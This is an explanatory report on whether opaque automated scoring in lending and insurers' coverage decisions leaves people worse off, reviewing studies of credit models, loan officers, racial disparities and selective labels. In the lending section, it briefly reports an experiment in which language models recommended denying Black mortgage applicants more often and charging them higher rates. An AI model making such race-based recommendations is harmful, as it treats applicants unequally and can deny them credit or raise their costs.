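# Opaque automated decisions in lending and access to medical care: do they leave people worse off?

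## What makes a decision opaque, and what counts as a worse outcome

Lenders, health insurers, hospitals and public agencies use automated scores to help decide who gets a loan and who gets medical care. A score is a number that software calculates from a person's records, usually to predict something such as how likely an applicant is to default or how ill a patient will become. These decisions are often opaque, meaning that neither the person scored nor a lawyer or doctor acting for them can find out how the decision was made.

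Critics say opaque decisions leave people worse off. They may mean that an automated system makes worse decisions than whatever it replaced, that it makes worse decisions for some groups, or that opacity itself causes harm. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

### A refused loan and a refused treatment

Suppose a US lender turns down a woman's application for a car loan. The law requires the lender to send her an adverse action notice, a statement of its reasons for refusing credit or offering worse terms. She can also look up the general weights that FICO, the best-known credit-scoring company, publishes for its score: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit.

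Bednarz and Przhedetsky (2023) point out in *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It* that the applicant still cannot learn what counts as good or bad behaviour within a category such as payment history. Her credit score also does not determine the decision alone, because lenders feed it into their own models alongside other data, which have reportedly included college grades and the time of day at which a person applied. The lender may not be able to explain the decision to her even if it wants to, because a vendor that supplies the model can withhold the code and the data behind it.

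Suppose a doctor recommends a course of injections for a man with back pain, and his insurer requires prior authorization, meaning approval before it agrees to pay. The insurer refuses. He receives a letter and can appeal to the insurer. If his coverage is private, he can then go to a reviewer independent of the plan, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a guide from the US health-policy research organisation KFF.

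He is less likely to learn whether software played a part. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI, and only half have a process for deciding when to tell patients. A few states, including Utah, require insurers to tell each enrollee. In other states, the man may contest a refusal without knowing that a prediction played a part in it.

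### Secrecy, complexity and not being told

Much of the vocabulary for opaque decisions comes from two works. Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, defined opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility" and described how firms maintain it by hiding information, requiring those who know it to keep it secret, and answering requests with millions of pages. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and machine learning itself. The distinction matters because disclosure can remedy secrecy but may not help a reader who cannot understand what is disclosed.

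Some decisions are opaque because the owner of the rule could publish it but chooses to keep it secret. Sometimes there are legitimate reasons for this. A firm that has spent money developing a scoring method may not want competitors to copy it, and applicants who know the exact rule may adjust their paperwork to suit it. Firms that rely on trade-secret protection have a further reason for secrecy, since the law protects only those that restrict disclosure, as Selbst and Barocas (2018) observe in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*.

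A model that is too complex for anyone to work through mentally stays opaque even after its owner publishes every line of it. A person can follow a rule that adds the same number of points for each extra thousand dollars of income. The rule is harder to follow if income raises the score up to some level and then lowers it, if small changes produce sudden jumps, or if the effect of income depends on dozens of other inputs. Selbst and Barocas treat being able to simulate a model in one's head as the minimum test of understanding it.

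Some people do not know that a score exists. Many scoring companies sell to other businesses and never deal with the people they score. Pasquale gives the example of an analytics firm that rates someone a "high cost" worker and never tells her. As early as 1973, a US government advisory committee set out the principle that no system of personal records should be kept secret from the public. The first remedy is notice, since people cannot ask for an explanation of a decision they do not know about.

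Another complaint, often confused with these, comes from people who know why they were refused but cannot see why that reason should count. Some Australians, for example, have claimed that lenders refused them because they used takeaway food services and digital subscriptions. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive, and disclosing them does not justify them.

### How a score becomes a refusal

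Underwriting is deciding whether to lend to an applicant and on what terms. To build an underwriting model, a lender collects records of past loans. Each record contains the borrower's details, *X*, and the outcome, *y*, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid. Developers train the model to predict *y*, which is called the target variable. The trained model, *f*(*X*), estimates the probability that an applicant with details *X* will default. The lender approves applicants whose estimated risk is below a chosen cutoff and may charge the riskier of them more.

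People make choices at each of these steps. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo held 2,409 pieces of information on each application and counted a loan as bad once the borrower had been behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Another lender could define default differently and get a different model from the same borrowers. The cutoff depends on how much risk a lender will accept, its products and the state of the market (Atif and Giudici, 2026, *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*). Staff at some lenders also overrule the score, for instance by rejecting anyone with a court judgment for debt.

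Health insurers review coverage before treatment (prior authorization), during it (concurrent review) and afterwards, when the bill arrives. They usually decide mainly whether the care is medically necessary. A doctor's office sends a request with supporting records, and the insurer's staff or software compares these with the plan's rules. Insurers approve most requests, and software can approve the simple ones quickly.

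In a 2024 survey of large insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of state regulators, 37% reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. The law requires many plans to have a medical professional review each denial. Mello and colleagues doubt that this review is always a meaningful check, because a reviewer who starts from a summary compiled by software may prejudge the case. They also note that some fear insurers press reviewers to follow the software's recommendation.

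### Four ways to be worse off

The most familiar measure is the average result, such as the share of loans that go bad or the health of all patients in a plan. It matters whose results are averaged, because a lender's profits can rise while its applicants do worse.

A decision can also be wrong about one person, whatever the average outcome. A lender may refuse someone who would have repaid, or an insurer may refuse care that the plan covers and the patient needs. Appeals bring some of these mistakes to light. In one study of Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run under government contract, insurers reversed nearly 82% of appealed denials wholly or in part. That rate can't be applied to all denials, because patients appeal only a small fraction of them, and those who appeal may well have the strongest cases.

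A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, which may or may not be unlawful or unjustified. Its size depends on the measure used, such as approval rates, error rates, or how often approved borrowers repay. When groups default at different rates, a lender generally cannot equalise all of these at once. Changing the approval cutoff can also change whether a disparity is found, even if the scores stay the same. Aggregate figures can mislead too. Atif and Giudici describe an analysis of US mortgage data in which race seemed to have little influence overall but a great deal among applications for large loans.

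Last, the process can do harm even when the final decision is right. A patient who wins on appeal has still waited for treatment. A borrower who gets no usable reason for a denial cannot correct a mistaken record, and may not bother to apply elsewhere.

An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. Of 1,000 people who apply for a loan, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B. A decision is correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default.

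| Method of deciding | Correct for group A | Correct for group B | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 600 (75%) | 150 (75%) | 750 (75%) |
| Complex, secret model | 680 (85%) | 130 (65%) | 810 (81%) |
| Simple, published formula | 672 (84%) | 148 (74%) | 820 (82%) |

A lender that switches from loan officers to the secret model makes 60 more correct decisions overall, with 80 more for group A and 20 fewer for group B. Because group A is four times the size of group B, the average rises and doesn't show group B's loss.

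### Compared with what

Whether the secret model leaves people worse off depends on the comparator, meaning whatever one measures the automated system against. Overall, the model is an improvement on loan officers, but compared with the published formula in the last row of the table, it makes ten more mistakes in every thousand decisions and is much worse for group B. Neither comparison shows that secrecy caused the harm, because publishing the model would not change any figure in the table. Opacity would be to blame only if it had kept someone from noticing and correcting group B's results.

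In practice, the alternative to a predictive model is often a set of office rules. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses the "bureaucratic counterfactual", which is what an organisation would do without a predictive model. For housing vouchers, researchers found that this meant priority categories based on a loose mix of values, including old ideas about the deserving poor, local ties and health needs. Nobody had designed these categories around particular housing outcomes, so an accurate model might compare well with them, or might simply serve a different aim.

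Comparing accuracy also does not show how people fared. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. Such a tool can help or harm a jobseeker only through what the caseworker does with it.

Human decisions can be opaque too, which makes them an awkward standard for judging automated ones. A loan officer may not know why one applicant seemed sounder than another, and may give a reason that came to mind afterwards. Selbst and Barocas note that people can easily face decisions made on secret grounds without any algorithm. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites research going back to 1954 in which statistical models predicted more accurately than people did. Mello and colleagues point to evidence that many coverage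 denials are mistaken, whether made by human reviewers or older rule-based programs. In KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, Mello worries that AI trained on past denials could "replicate a bad human system".

Software is easier than loan officers to audit, that is, to have examined by someone outside the team that runs the system, in one respect. An auditor can rerun a model on the same application with one detail changed, but only with access to the model. To test loan officers this way, the auditor has to send in matched applicants.

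### The outcomes that nobody observes

A lender finds out whether the people it approved repay, but never whether the people it refused would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A model trained on past loans therefore estimates how likely default is among approved applicants with given details, P(*y* | *X*, approved), while the lender wants an estimate for all applicants with those details, P(*y* | *X*).

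Monedo took the rare step of approving 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those it had approved in the ordinary way. The model evidently screened out a good deal of risk, but it also appears to have refused people who would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues put the company's usual acceptance rate at between 20% and 40%. If the two sets of loans are comparable, these figures suggest that between a sixth and about a quarter of the people it refused would have repaid. Without the random sample, those refusals would not appear in any record as mistakes.

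Testing a lending model only on previously approved applicants also makes it look better than it is. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test suggested that about 1.4% of the model's approvals would go bad. On a representative pool, the figure was about 21%.

Lenders use "reject inference", a family of methods, to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid. On Monedo's data, the best of these methods lowered the bad rate among approved loans from 23.9% to 22.1%, while assuming that every refused applicant would default gave worse results than ignoring them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proposes using differences between decision-makers, since an applicant refused by one officer might have got a loan from another. The problem remains open, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the harder case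 in which people change their behaviour in response to the model.

Similarly, an insurer that refuses a treatment can in principle follow the patient's health afterwards, but cannot observe how the patient would have done with the treatment.

### Why the known cases are not a fair sample

Researchers can study only the systems they can access. Pasquale wrote in 2015 that proprietary scoring methods escaped scrutiny except on the rare occasions when a whistleblower went to court or leaked information. Patients have since brought class actions over the use of algorithms in coverage denials, and according to KFF, these cases were still in court in May 2026. Lawsuits and leaks begin with a grievance, so they disproportionately expose systems that somebody believes have failed. Companies that voluntarily open their models to researchers probably bias the evidence the other way, since they are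 likely to expect good results.

Failures that nobody notices are also missing from the record. Patients who do not know that software was involved do not sue over it, and many insurers neither document the accuracy of their models nor test them for bias. Mello and colleagues say that concrete evidence is scarce on how widely insurers use these tools and how well they work. A well-documented case can therefore show that a certain harm happened and how, but not how common it is among systems that nobody has examined. Estimates based on such cases could be too high or too low.

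## Automated underwriting compared with loan officers

Researchers have compared automated underwriting with human judgement in car loans, mortgages, small-business loans and high-cost personal loans. People who apply online differ from people who apply at a branch, so a simple comparison of automated and traditional lenders would mislead. The more convincing studies rely on experiments or chance events that expose similar applicants to each method, or on loans where someone other than the lender bears the risk of default.

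### Profit and default on car loans

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in car lending that randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, report that the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans underwritten by people. The difference in default rates is relative, so if 200 of every 1,000 loans underwritten by people had defaulted, about 186 of the algorithm's would have. An earlier draft of the paper put the sample at 140,000 applications.

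The lender gave the human underwriters guidelines on how to weigh risk factors such as credit score and income when pricing a loan, as Jansen and colleagues explain in an appendix. With these guidelines, the underwriters matched the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans. Their results worsened as loans became riskier and more complicated, while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady.

Jansen and colleagues think people have trouble weighing many facts at once. They also suspect a conflict of interest, since an underwriter may want to get a loan approved even when it would leave the employer worse off. The gap between people and the algorithm was wider around the approval thresholds where such a conflict was most likely. Indarte (2021), discussing a draft of the study at a conference, said "strategic manipulation" was most beneficial around these thresholds.

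Random assignment covered all the applications, but the profit and default figures cover only those that became loans. If the algorithm approved different people, or made offers that different people accepted, then part of its advantage came from who the borrowers were, and the same borrower would not necessarily have been less likely to default under the algorithm than under a loan officer.

*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) examined a large car-finance company that adopted automated credit scoring, and estimated that its profit rose by roughly $1,000 a loan. About half of the increase came from screening out high-risk borrowers and half from lending more generously to low-risk ones. Some customers presumably got a better deal, while others lost access to the company's loans.

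### Bias that came from a bonus

Average loan performance can't show whether loan officers hold some groups to a higher standard. If one group includes more very safe applicants, its loans will perform better on average even when officers treat everyone alike. The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at borderline cases. If officers are harder on immigrants, immigrants who only just get a loan will tend to be more profitable for the lender than native-born applicants who only just get one.

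Loan files do not record how close a decision was, so researchers need another way to identify borderline cases. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, did this at a British lender whose branches assigned first-time applicants to loan examiners by blind rotation. An applicant's chance of getting a loan differed by 36 percentage points between the strictest and the most lenient examiners.

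In an invented example, a lenient examiner lends to 70 of every 100 applicants and earns the company £20,000, while a strict one lends to 60 and earns £17,000. Because the rota gives both examiners similar applicants, the extra £3,000 must come from the ten borrowers whom only the lenient examiner would approve. Those borderline borrowers are therefore worth £300 each on average. Repeating the calculation separately for immigrants and native-born applicants shows whether the examiners apply the same standard to both.

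Dobbie and colleagues used records of 45,507 applicants and 254 examiners from 2012 to 2014. A borderline native-born borrower brought the lender £197, and a borderline immigrant brought in £570 more. Borderline older borrowers brought in £348 more than younger ones, while men and women did not differ significantly. A conventional comparison of average borrowers would have put the gap between immigrants and native-born borrowers at £102.

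Dobbie and colleagues attribute the bias against immigrants and older people to the examiners' bonus, which rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted within the first few months. The company made much of its money later, when customers borrowed again. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than others who were equally profitable in the long run, possibly because they had less spare cash to cover an unexpected expense. When the researchers repeated the test using early default in place of long-run profit, they found no significant bias against either group. Prejudice is an unlikely explanation, since the lender usually matched immigrants with examiners of the same background.

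They then trained one machine-learning model to predict long-run profit and another to predict early default. They tested the models on borrowers accepted by the most lenient fifth of examiners, working out what would have happened if the models had rejected some of those borrowers. The table compares the models with the next most lenient fifth of examiners, whose rejection rate was 8.5 percentage points higher.

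| Basis for the extra refusals | Change in profit per applicant | Change in default rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter examiners | −£29 | −2.3 |
| Credit score bought by the lender | +£9 | −0.5 |
| Models without nationality, age or sex | +£33 | −3.9 |
| Models with all the data | +£38 | −4.8 |

The examiners did worse on profit than if they had refused applicants at random. They were much better at avoiding early default, which the lender paid them to do.

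Dobbie and colleagues estimate that the lender would have earned 21% more per applicant, and 61% more on borderline cases, if the profit model had made all the decisions. The model also showed no sign of bias by nationality, age or sex. The profit estimates are less secure than the figures in the table because they assume that the model correctly predicts the profit from people who never borrowed, and that assumption is subject to the selective labels problem.

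Much of the improvement came from changing the target variable. The examiners' decisions were already similar to those of a rule for minimising early default, so a model trained on early default would probably have put immigrants and older people at a similar disadvantage. The human process was also opaque. An applicant refused by a strict examiner could not know that a colleague in the same branch would have approved the loan, and the company had no reason to suspect a problem from the default figures it used to judge its staff.

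### Automating the paperwork

Automation can change who gets a loan even when the software predicts nothing about the borrower. In 2020 the US government set up the Paycheck Protection Program to help small firms through the pandemic. The government guaranteed the loans in full and set most of their terms, including the amount, which was two and a half times a firm's monthly payroll. Private lenders processed the applications for a fee. They received far more applications than they could handle and largely decided whom to serve first.

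In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) estimated the race of business owners from their names and locations for 4.2 million of these loans. Fintech lenders, which process loans mostly by software, made 17.4% of all the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of fintech loans and only 3.3% of loans from small banks, the least automated lenders.

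Those figures could simply reflect where Black business owners chose to apply. A better test comes from smaller banks that outsourced their processing to a software company partway through the program. Black-owned firms had been getting 4.4% of these banks' loans. After the switch, their share rose by 6 percentage points relative to that at comparable banks that had not automated. The increase was still 4.3 points after Howell and colleagues controlled for loan size, the firm's location and other characteristics.

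Costs explain part of the change. Lenders earned a 5% fee on loans of up to $350,000. On the median fintech loan of $15,338, that was about $770, which does not pay for much staff time. Black-owned firms more often needed small loans and operated in places with few bank branches.

Howell and colleagues attribute some of the remainder to prejudice among bank staff. Automation had a larger effect in places that scored higher on measures of hostility to Black people, such as racist Google searches. This evidence is indirect because places differ in many ways, though the researchers tried to rule out other local explanations.

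The study also used data from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 completed applications to lenders more or less at random. Black-owned firms were as likely as others to get the loan when Lendio sent their applications to a fintech lender, but 3.9 percentage points less likely when it sent them to a conventional lender. In the latter case they were also 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan at all, so being sent to a bank did lasting harm to some of them.

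Some of the data came from Ocrolus, a company that analyses financial documents for lenders. One of the study's authors worked there, and Howell was an unpaid contractor. A bigger limitation is that the banks were automating tasks such as payroll checks, and had no need to predict default. The government had also published the rules on who qualified and for how much. The results are good evidence that Black-owned firms gained when software took over from overstretched staff, but little evidence of how a secret risk model would treat them.

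### Interest rates on guaranteed mortgages

When a lender bears the risk of default, it can defend a higher interest rate by arguing that the borrower was riskier. Researchers can check that defence for many American mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee investors against default. They charge the lender for the guarantee according to a grid based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. The lender therefore faces the same charge for default risk on two borrowers in the same cell of the grid. If one of them pays a higher rate, the lender's exposure to default cannot be the reason.

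Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, applied this reasoning to mortgages sold to the two companies and to those insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency. Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers with equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. The researchers estimated that this cost Black and Latino borrowers over $450 million a year in total.

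Fintech lenders had a similar gap to other lenders on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but a smaller one on FHA loans made between 2009 and 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

The 2019 working paper was more favourable to fintech lenders, and its figures still circulate. In it, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that minority borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on home-purchase mortgages and 3.6 more on refinancing, at a total cost of $765 million a year. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so a gap of 7.9 adds about $200 to the first year's interest on a $250,000 mortgage. The draft also put the gap at fintech lenders about 40% lower, but the published results do not support a general claim that fintech lenders have a smaller gap.

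Software can charge minority borrowers more without any information about race. A lender makes more money by raising prices for customers who are unlikely to shop around, and a pricing model may identify them from their address or how they apply. If those customers are disproportionately Black or Latino, the result is a racial gap in prices. Bartlett and colleagues count such a gap as discrimination because they read US fair-lending law as allowing differences only for reasons connected with creditworthiness.

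The size of the gap also depends on what else researchers adjust for. *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending* (2021), an article in the trade publication National Mortgage Professional, reports on a study by Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that found little or no gap at fintech lenders. That study adjusted for loan size, which matters because a lender's fixed costs are a larger share of a small loan. Borrowers can also pay an upfront fee, known as points, to lower their interest rate, and differences in points may account for some of the apparent gap on FHA loans.

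### Refusals by lenders and by race-blind software

In the same working paper, lenders who dealt with applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference, according to *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Bartlett and colleagues estimated that discrimination accounted for 0.74 million to 1.3 million rejected applications from 2009 to 2015.

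Later work with more detailed data suggests that lender bias plays a smaller role. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential mortgage records that included recommendations from the automated underwriting systems lenders run applications through. Minority applicants were less likely to get a favourable recommendation from these systems, which do not take race into account. They also tended to have lower credit scores and to be borrowing more heavily. Risk factors in the records explained most of the racial gap in lenders' own refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained.

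The automated recommendations helped the researchers interpret the remaining gap between white and minority applicants. If race-blind software still favours white applicants over minority applicants who look identical in the researchers' data, its recommendations must depend on something missing from those data. Loan officers' decisions may depend on the same thing. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that such factors explain at least part of the gap. In a working-paper version, they add that unequal treatment by lenders has recently mattered less than earlier research suggested.

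Replacing loan officers with automated underwriting software may not close the racial gap in refusals. Bhutta and colleagues noted in a 2021 draft that lenders often set tougher standards than the software does, so relying on the software alone might increase approvals. But the software's recommendations also differ by race, because they depend on credit scores and debts that differ by race.

Other software may respond to race itself if given that information. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which Bowen and colleagues gave general-purpose language models mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's race or credit score. The models recommended denying Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested higher interest rates for them. The gaps were largest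 for people with low credit scores. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates. The experiment dates from 2024 and measured recommendations, so it is weak evidence about newer models or how lenders use them.

### Whether the borrower gains too

Most of these results measure the lender's success. In the car-loan experiment, the algorithm's loans defaulted less often but carried higher interest rates. Borrowers who avoid default keep their cars and protect their credit records, but paying more interest leaves them worse off unless the alternative was no loan. The 10.2% rise in profit combines these effects and could have come partly at customers' expense.

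The conflict is sharper at the British lender, whose loans averaged £290 at an annual rate of 663%. Customers in good standing could top up their loan after a month, and the lender's profits depended largely on these top-ups. Differences in repayment of the original loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit. The profit model would therefore have favoured people likely to keep borrowing at very high rates.

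It is unclear whether that would have helped immigrants and older applicants. About 27% of all applicants wanted the money for an emergency, and a refusal might have left them in serious difficulty. But borderline borrowers defaulted on 44.7% of their first loans, so some applicants may have been better off with a refusal. Dobbie and colleagues say they cannot estimate the effect on borrowers' welfare, because economists do not know enough about how high-cost credit affects the people who use it.

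More accurate scoring can also make it easier for lenders to charge people the most they will pay. In her thesis *When All Data Is Credit Data* (2023), Aggarwal writes that credit scoring that uses machine learning and unconventional data could improve access to credit for people on low incomes. But she warns that lenders may use it to target them with higher prices, or may extend affordable credit mainly to the better-off.

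The pandemic loans are the clearest case of borrowers gaining. The interest rate was 1%, and the government forgave any loan that a firm spent on approved expenses such as wages and rent. By January 2022 it had forgiven 85% of the money lent. A Black-owned firm that got one of these loans because its bank had automated its lending was almost certainly better off.

### Other lenders and changing conditions

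Each of these findings depends on how the people in the comparison worked. The British examiners had an unusual bonus scheme, and about one in ten left each month. Dobbie and colleagues expect bias to vary between lenders, and think prejudice may matter more where staff and applicants do not share a background. A lender with experienced staff and better incentives might gain less from a model. Other lenders might close some of the gap between their staff and a model by changing how they pay them.

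More recent work on car loans supports the finding that automated underwriting performs better. Khoei compares loans just above certain credit-score cutoffs, where lenders mostly use software, with loans just below them, where people more often decide. Borrowers on either side are similar, so a sudden change in loan performance at the cutoff probably comes from the underwriting method.

Khoei also asks why so many lenders still employ human underwriters if software does better. Perhaps underwriters help protect lenders against sudden change. A model trained in ordinary times can go wrong when borrowers' circumstances change in ways its data do not cover, as they did when the pandemic began, whereas an underwriter may notice that a restaurant job is no longer secure. If so, comparisons made in calm years will overstate the benefit of removing underwriters altogether.

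## Complex credit models compared with simple ones

Replacing a loan officer with software changes incentives, prejudice and the handling of paperwork at the same time. Comparing a complex statistical model with a simple one that predicts default from the same loan records comes closer to isolating the effect of complexity.

The usual simple model is logistic regression, which gives each fact about an applicant a fixed weight and adds up the results:

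log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the predicted probability of default, each *x* is a fact such as income or loan size, and each *b* after the first is the weight on one of those facts. Anyone with the weights can work out how an extra $10,000 of income changes the prediction.

A random forest, a common complex model, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts borrowers with a series of yes-or-no questions. XGBoost, another popular method, builds trees one after another so that each corrects errors in the earlier ones. Neither method produces a short list of weights that a person could consult.

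### Who gains from a more flexible model

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared logistic regression with a machine-learning model, a random forest, on about 10 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. Each model was used to predict borrowers' risk of default, as a hypothetical lender would. The study counted borrowers as winners if the random forest gave them a lower risk than logistic regression did.

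About 65% of white and Asian borrowers gained from the more complex model, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to the Stone Centre's *Predictably unequal?*, the researchers' own summary of their study.

A more flexible model can lower the predicted risk for more than half of borrowers without changing the average. Suppose logistic regression gives 100 borrowers a 5% risk each. A more flexible model might put 60 of them at 2% and the other 40 at 9.5%, which still averages 5%. If one racial group is overrepresented among those 40, its members are less likely than other borrowers to get a lower predicted risk, even though neither model has any information about race.

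The simple model may have understated the 40 losers' risk. In that case, the complex model is more accurate, but they are still worse off because they now pay more or lose the loan.

Fuster and colleagues also simulated a competitive mortgage market, in which machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between racial groups and within them. But it allowed some people from disadvantaged groups to get mortgages they otherwise could not get. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* describes a similar pattern in actual lending, where automated underwriting is associated with smaller racial gaps in approval and slightly larger gaps in cost.

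Because of the selective labels problem, the simulation gives little direct evidence about the people who might gain access.

Other comparisons are more favorable to complex models. Atif and Giudici cite work by Bono and colleagues on a large UK credit dataset, in which machine learning improved accuracy without systematically making outcomes less fair. In Atif and Giudici's own tests on US mortgage applications, models built from decision trees were more accurate than logistic regression, and their errors were spread more evenly across groups. All four models they tested still failed a statistical test for equal errors. The public mortgage records they used show lenders' decisions but not repayment, so these results provide little evidence about how well the models predict default.

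These findings can be consistent with those of Fuster and colleagues, because a new model might spread its errors more evenly while raising predicted risk for more Black borrowers than white ones.

### Flexibility or a guess at race

Fuster and colleagues considered two reasons why Black and Hispanic borrowers might gain less. The first is that a flexible model can capture real patterns that logistic regression misses, for instance that a small down payment matters much more when the borrower also has a low credit score. The second, which they call triangulation, is that the model might use a combination of other facts as a stand-in for the borrower's race. This would indirectly bring race back into the scoring model, where US law bars lenders from using it.

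The researchers fitted the models with and without race to test whether the random forest's advantage came from inferring race or from its flexibility. If it came from inferring race, giving race to the logistic regression should close most of the gap. If it came from flexibility, the logistic regression would still lag behind.

Flexibility explained most of the change, so removing every clue to race from the data would leave most of the added disparity in place. Removing a single suspect variable may achieve even less. Hurlin and colleagues, whose work Atif and Giudici describe, found that correlated variables can replace it when the lender retrains the model.

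### Why a better algorithm cannot repair a thin file

Some people have thin credit files, with few accounts or a short history, which give any model less information to use. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied credit scores using the files of 50 million Americans from TransUnion, a company that compiles credit reports. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used competitor to the FICO score, on people who had applied for mortgages.

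The study included applicants whom lenders had refused by checking whether each person later fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a car loan or credit card. This partly solves the selective labels problem, because how people repay other debts is a good but imperfect guide to how they would have repaid a mortgage.

The main measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

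The credit score's AUC was 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. This means that if you paired people who defaulted with people who did not, the score would rank 28 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order in the first group and 15 in the second. Minority consumers were roughly twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

Blattner and Nelson found that adjusting credit models to fit minority borrowers better did not meaningfully narrow the gap in accuracy between them and the majority. Using the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants, they trained separate models for each group, and also reweighted the data so that each group counted equally. The result held for both logistic regression with 35 variables and tree-based models with 219. The same variables predicted default in much the same way for both groups, so there were few patterns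 specific to minority borrowers for a better algorithm to capture.

Differences in the contents of credit files explained about half of the gap. Minority and low-income applicants more often had thin files, past defaults or only one type of loan, all of which make a score less informative. Adding records of payday loans did not help.

The remaining gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspect that these people have more volatile incomes, making a first missed payment harder to predict. They could not rule out that other data, such as bank transactions, would improve the predictions.

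A noisy score can lead to a refusal even when it is not biased against anyone. In Blattner and Nelson's model of lending, the lender combines an applicant's score with the average for similar applicants, and relies less on the score when it is noisier. In the simplest case, with only one score to go on, the weight on the score is

*w* = *V* / (*V* + *N*),

where *V* is the variance of true creditworthiness among applicants and *N* is the variance of the noise in the score.

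Suppose applicants average 600 on some scale, the lender requires 640, and one applicant scores 700. If the variance of true creditworthiness (*V*) equals the variance of the noise in scores (*N*), the lender gives the score a weight of one half, estimates the applicant's creditworthiness at 650, and approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, which makes *N* nearly five times as large. The weight then falls to about 17% and the estimate to 617, so the lender refuses a minority applicant with the same score.

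By one estimate, making scores equally precise across groups would cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who had been refused even though lending to them made economic sense. These figures come from a model that holds the rest of the mortgage market constant, so they are less certain than the differences in AUC.

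A thin file can also stay thin, because someone refused credit has fewer chances to build a repayment record. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, found that Black adults and people from low-income families already had significantly lower credit scores by age 25, and that the differences lasted throughout adulthood.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

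An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can trace how each input changes the score. If it were as accurate as a complex model, lenders would have little reason to use one that nobody can follow.

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) compares logistic regression, XGBoost and a hybrid of the two. It uses a standard dataset on credit-card default in Taiwan and a survey of people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The East African data do not record loan repayment, so for those countries the models predicted whether someone had a bank account.

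| Model | AUC, Taiwan card default | AUC, East African bank accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.719 | 0.854 |
| XGBoost | 0.775 | 0.873 |
| Hybrid | 0.776 | 0.869 |

In Taiwan, logistic regression put about 28 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order, and XGBoost about 22. The gap was much smaller in East Africa. Kanziga and colleagues also cite a 2015 comparison of 41 methods across several credit datasets, in which methods that combine many models raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.05.

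The hybrid adds a correction from XGBoost, which is opaque, to the logistic regression's prediction, which is readable. For each person, one can calculate how much of the result comes from the readable part. Kanziga and colleagues classed a prediction as driven by machine learning when the opaque correction accounted for more than 30% of it. In East Africa, such predictions were 18 percentage points more common for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points more common for people with at most a primary education than for those with more schooling. The rates for men and women were almost the same.

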